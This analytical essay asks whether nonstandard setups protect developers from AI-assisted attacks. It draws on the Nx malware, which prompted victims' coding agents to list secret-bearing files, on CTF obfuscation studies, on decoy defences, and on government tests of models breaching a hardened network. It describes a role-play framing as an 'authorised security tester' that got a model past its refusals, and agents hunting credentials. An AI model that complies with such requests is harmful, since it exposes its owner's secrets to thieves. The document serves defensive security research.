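On 26 August 2025, an attacker published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript projects. Installing one ran malware that searched the developer's machine for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. Ordinary code did part of the searching, but the malware also prompted any coding agent it found (Claude Code, Google's Gemini or Amazon Q) to list files that might contain secrets. Hundreds of compromised agents ran on machines the attacker had never seen, so the attack is a rare real-world test of whether an unusual setup protects its owner.

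### Why the AI search often failed in the Nx attack

More than 1,700 developers had secrets published online, and the security company Wiz obtained data on over a thousand of these cases. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, about half of the victims had at least one of the three agents, and the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files stolen this way, compared with over 2,000 in all the leaks.

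Wiz doesn't say whether "cases" includes victims who had no agent. It probably does, because stolen files turned up in 250 cases, just under a quarter of the whole sample. If so, the search produced files for up to half of the victims who had an agent, although many of those files were harmless.

The table sorts the failures by cause. The percentages have different bases, so they don't add up to a total.

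| Why the AI search failed | How often | What protected the owner |
|---|---|---|
| The machine had no agent | About half of victims | A missing tool |
| The model refused | Almost a quarter of Claude interactions, fewer for Gemini | The model's training |
| The agent could reach only its working folder | Almost a quarter of Gemini interactions | A default safeguard |
| The agent's configuration didn't work | A recurring problem, with no figure | Missing credit, faulty logins and similar accidents |
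| The agent searched only Nx's own folder | Many cases, with no figure | The agent's failure to look further |

Wiz describes no case in which an agent looked for keys in the usual place and gave up because the owner had moved them. Such cases may have happened without leaving a trace in the leaked data, but most of the failures Wiz found were unrelated to where the owner kept things.

Whether an agent refuses depends mainly on what the attacker asks for. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, identified four versions of the attacker's request, published over about two hours, and ran each on a test Mac. Claude always refused the first, which openly asked for wallets and keys. The second described the agent as an authorised security tester, and Claude listed 181,071 text files in response. Wiz, however, links that description to refusals among the real victims. The same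 description can evidently work on one occasion and fail on another, so an owner can't count on a refusal.

Gemini's default folder limit protected people who had not changed it. A developer who had loosened it would have had a less common setup and less protection. The limit was also unreliable. In one of McCarty's tests, Gemini searched only the empty folder where it had started, but when McCarty repeated the request, it searched elsewhere and listed about 408,000 files.

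Some configuration failures were also due to safeguards. The malware tried to run Claude in a mode that skips requests for permission, but on some machines this mode still needed the user's approval. Missing credit and faulty logins were accidental problems on individual machines, so they come closer to protection by an unusual setup. But a faulty login that blocks a thief also keeps the owner from using the agent.

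The searches confined to Nx's own folder look most like substitution, because the agent acted as though everything relevant were there. They typically returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. An agent that never left that folder would have missed a developer's keys whether they were in `~/.aws` or had been moved to `~/work/keys`, so moving them would have given no extra protection.

### Missing tools and the malware's ordinary code

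Missing tools limited the malware more than any other difference between machines. The AI search couldn't start on a machine without an agent. The malware published what it had stolen only if GitHub's command-line tool was installed and the malware could use it to create a public repository in the victim's account. On other machines, it could collect secrets and save them to disk, but it didn't send them out.

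This is diversity rather than secrecy, since the missing tool would have blocked that step even if the attacker had known it was missing. Wiz studied leaked data, so its sample leaves out every machine where a missing tool prevented the leak, and its figures may understate how often a machine's setup protected its owner. But the attacker could have got around this obstacle by sending the data somewhere other than GitHub. Wiz thinks the attacker chose GitHub to avoid running a server that investigators might trace.

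Hiding the cloud keys in an unusual folder would have given the shop's developer little protection from the malware's ordinary code, which collected and published environment variables along with GitHub and npm tokens. One of the shop's environment variables contains the location of the keys, so the malware would have published that location without an agent's help. The keys themselves would have stayed on the machine unless the AI search or a later attack took them.

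The stolen tokens did far more damage than the files that agents found. Attackers used them to make public over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the repositories that exposed them. A token meets Kerckhoffs's standard because its owner can replace it, but replacing it helps only if the owner finds out about the theft and acts quickly. Most of the organisations that Wiz warned had not known they were affected.

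### What happened on a Mac

McCarty's tests also show an agent recovering from a wrong assumption about the machine. Gemini answered the attacker's first request with a search command that used Linux options. The command failed because the Mac's version of the program doesn't support them. Gemini read the error and removed the options, and its second command found 37,810 files. It succeeded every time McCarty repeated the test.

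The fourth version of the request stated that the machine ran Linux. Claude carried it out on the Mac without objecting and listed 89 files, but it didn't search Mac folders such as `/Library` and `/Applications`. McCarty thinks the mention of Linux narrowed the search. That is plausible, but this version also asked for fewer file types, so the wrong assumption doesn't fully explain the small total.

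In both tests the thief's search started from a wrong assumption about the machine, but only one of the assumptions caused an error. Agents working for their owners also tend to adapt when a command fails and carry on when it appears to work. An unusual setup is therefore most likely to protect its owner when the thief's search finishes without an error but misses something. Macs are common, so an owner doesn't need a rare setup to benefit.

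One failed search does not mean that the next will fail. Claude produced a useful list in only two of ten runs of the third version. At that rate, five independent runs would have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). Some Nx victims ran the malware more than once.

### Security challenges in disguise

The Nx agents each received one hastily written request, and their makers' safeguards were mostly still in place. Agents that set out to solve a security problem and have time to work on it give a better idea of how much protection unfamiliarity provides. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver exploits a deliberate weakness in a program to recover secret text called the flag.

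The researchers chose 16 published challenges written in Python. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrote each one in 23 ways that left its behaviour unchanged, so the original method of attack still worked. It could rename every variable and function, or insert loops, conditions, functions and comments that did nothing. It could also run the code through an obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to read, in this case by encrypting its text and compressing the result.

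The researchers tested nine models from 2025 and also ran four of them with extra reasoning, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, giving 1,040 attempts per type of change. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Change to the program | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
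| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator alone | 28.4% |

The four additions together reduced success more than expected from their separate effects. If each had reduced success by the same proportion as it did alone, about 82% of attempts would still have succeeded, but only 64.0% did. The tool also used less of each addition when combining them, so that the program didn't grow much longer than with one type alone.

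The obfuscator was more effective than its score suggests. In three of the 16 challenges, the agent only had to run the program to get the flag, and the models solved these almost every time, no matter how the code had been changed. If all their attempts at those three succeeded, only about 12% of their attempts at the other 13 did.

Moving a key folder resembles renaming a variable, which barely affected the models. A machine with many odd arrangements might be more like the programs with several additions, but it would also confuse the owner's agent. The agents made nearly twice as many tool calls on programs with all four additions as on the originals, and the owner would pay for similar extra work in every session.

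The disguises mostly made the agents run out of tokens and seldom misled them. Each attempt had a limit of 200,000 tokens, and 97.9% of failures came from reaching it. Only 1.1% came from submitting three wrong flags. In one attempt at an obfuscated challenge, an agent recognised that the code was compressed but made an error in its decompression script, and it ran out of tokens soon after fixing the error. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might have succeeded, but Honarvar and colleagues didn't test larger budgets.

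Two features of the experiment favoured the attackers. The agents knew a flag existed, whereas a thief's agent that finds `~/.aws` empty can't be sure the machine has any keys. That knowledge helps because agents can ignore valuable things they aren't looking for, as the experiments with planted solutions showed. The researchers also chose challenges that earlier models could reliably solve, so the results show how much difficulty a disguise adds to an easy problem.

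The challenges were public too, and models may have seen solutions during training. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a separate study, CTFusion, in which success fell by 29% after researchers removed answers that models had memorised. Attackers' agents may be less capable on private systems than public tests suggest, but this would benefit every private system, not only unusual ones.

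### Decoys that exploit the same habit

A defender can also deliberately mislead an attacker's agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques, most of which plant false information in places the agent will read, such as logs, file names and settings files. A cloak makes something valuable look worthless or hides it from the model. Honey is a fake password or address that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. A trap wastes the agent's time, for instance with three files that each point to the next for the password.

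Many of these decoys work because of the same prior that leads agents to assume a common setup. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that models were drawn to whatever resembled a textbook case, such as the word "admin" or a software version with a famous flaw. In 20 trials, an agent given a folder called `private_docs` consistently followed a chain of 250 folders inside it to the end. An effective decoy therefore looks ordinary to the model. It puts something false in the expected place rather than just leaving that place empty, as moving the keys to `~/work/keys` does.

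The researchers tested the whole defence on 11 practice machines, using the attack tool PentestGPT with GPT-4o. They ran it on each machine three times without decoys and three times with ten decoys. The agent never found a way in with the decoys in place, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate for the defence, but on four of the machines it had also failed to break in without them. The result is still strong for the other seven, though only against a model from 2024.

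An attacker who knows about the decoys can train or instruct the agent to avoid them. GPT-4o initially fell for 84% of the planted items in a separate test. (For most techniques, this means only that the false claim entered the agent's notes.) The most balanced countermeasure, which combined several ways of recognising decoys, reduced this to about 14%, but it also rejected a quarter of the harmless information. Even then, if encounters are independent, the chance that an agent falls for at least one of ten decoys is

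1 − (1 − 0.142)¹⁰ ≈ 78%

Telling the agent to distrust anything that resembled a decoy reduced the rate to about 1%, but the agent then rejected 94% of harmless information, so it would have been of little use to a thief.

A setup that is unusual by accident gives its owner few of these benefits. An empty folder doesn't lead the agent away from the real keys or alert anyone that the agent was there. It is also usually a single obstacle, whereas the defence needed several decoys to stop an attacker that could recognise most of them.

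Later work suggests that well-designed decoys can still mislead newer agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that lures attackers into an isolated imitation of the real system. In its experiments with an attack agent called ARTEX, every real target survived and every confirmed break-in was on the imitation. The paper also cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. Coding agents behave similarly when they notice an unusual fact about a user's setup and proceed anyway.

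But attackers are adapting as well. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes agents that recognise decoy systems and skip them, and notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a decoy defence with an equally hardened system that has no decoys. Without that comparison, a defender who fixes a real weakness while adding decoys may credit the decoys with protection that came from the fix.

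OpenAI recommended decoys at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, after a breach by AI agents that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Tracebit, which sells decoys and so has an interest in the advice, quotes OpenAI as saying that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". An attacker who knows that any password might be a decoy that triggers an alarm has to hesitate before using real passwords too.

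### A hardened network with no planted way in

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

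Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the test network had three separate systems for managing accounts and permissions, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitored individual machines for attacks. The models started on a Linux machine with access to the network but no passwords for it. They had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the most sensitive part of the network. AISI gave them only this goal and had not deliberately left a way in.

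The models couldn't repeat a known route, so they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. Investigating in this way is the opposite of substitution, because testing guesses against the system exposes the wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

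The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. No human or AI defenders responded to alarms, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. A configuration error in the network's router also let the models disguise their connections from the start as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.

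Like the shop's forgotten link, the router error left open a path to something valuable. An unusual setup can give intruders a way in as well as obstruct them, and an attacker who tests many possibilities may find that opening before the owner does.

Zero Energy doesn't directly test odd arrangements like the shop's, because it was a small network without real users or the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in most companies. AISI does describe it as unusual in one respect, since it ran entirely on its own computers while most organisations now rely on cloud services. The models still got in, but they may have been familiar with this kind of setup because public text contains a great deal about traditional Windows networks.

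In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company network. AISI reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Because models are changing rapidly, conclusions drawn from the agents in the Nx attack, or from GPT-4o's response to decoys, may be badly out of date.

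Even the newest models fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the most difficult category. Nothing in these results suggests that the failures were due to files being kept in unexpected places.

### What remains against a capable attacker

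Moving a key folder can still protect it from a thief whose code checks only the default location. It may also help against an agent that makes one brief search, as many did in the Nx attack. It would probably add very little protection against an agent as persistent as GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 365 times the limit in the Evolve-CTF experiment. If searching the developer's home folder took 50,000 tokens, the search would add less than 0.1% to such a run, or about 11 cents at the same average price per token.

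Such a short delay matters only if somebody is watching. The 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for Zero Energy might have given active defenders time to notice and disconnect it, but a search of the developer's home folder would take only seconds or minutes. Fake keys that trigger an alert would help the developer more, although a capable thief might recognise them.

Not every thief will have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. Malware like the Nx attacker's has to use whatever agent the victim has installed, and the victim's account pays for it. In that case, the maker's safeguards and the harness's limits offer real but imperfect protection, including to developers who keep everything in the usual place.

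No published experiment has tested the shop's situation directly. Researchers could do so with the paired machines proposed earlier for comparing generations of agents, differing only in where the keys are stored. They would need to include runs in which the agent finds the default folder empty and the request doesn't tell it to continue. If newer agents stopped there as often as older ones, moving the folder would appear more effective than it does on present evidence. The results from Zero Energy make that outcome unlikely for an agent with a clear goal and plenty of time, but they are weaker evidence about an agent with a vague request and only a few minutes.
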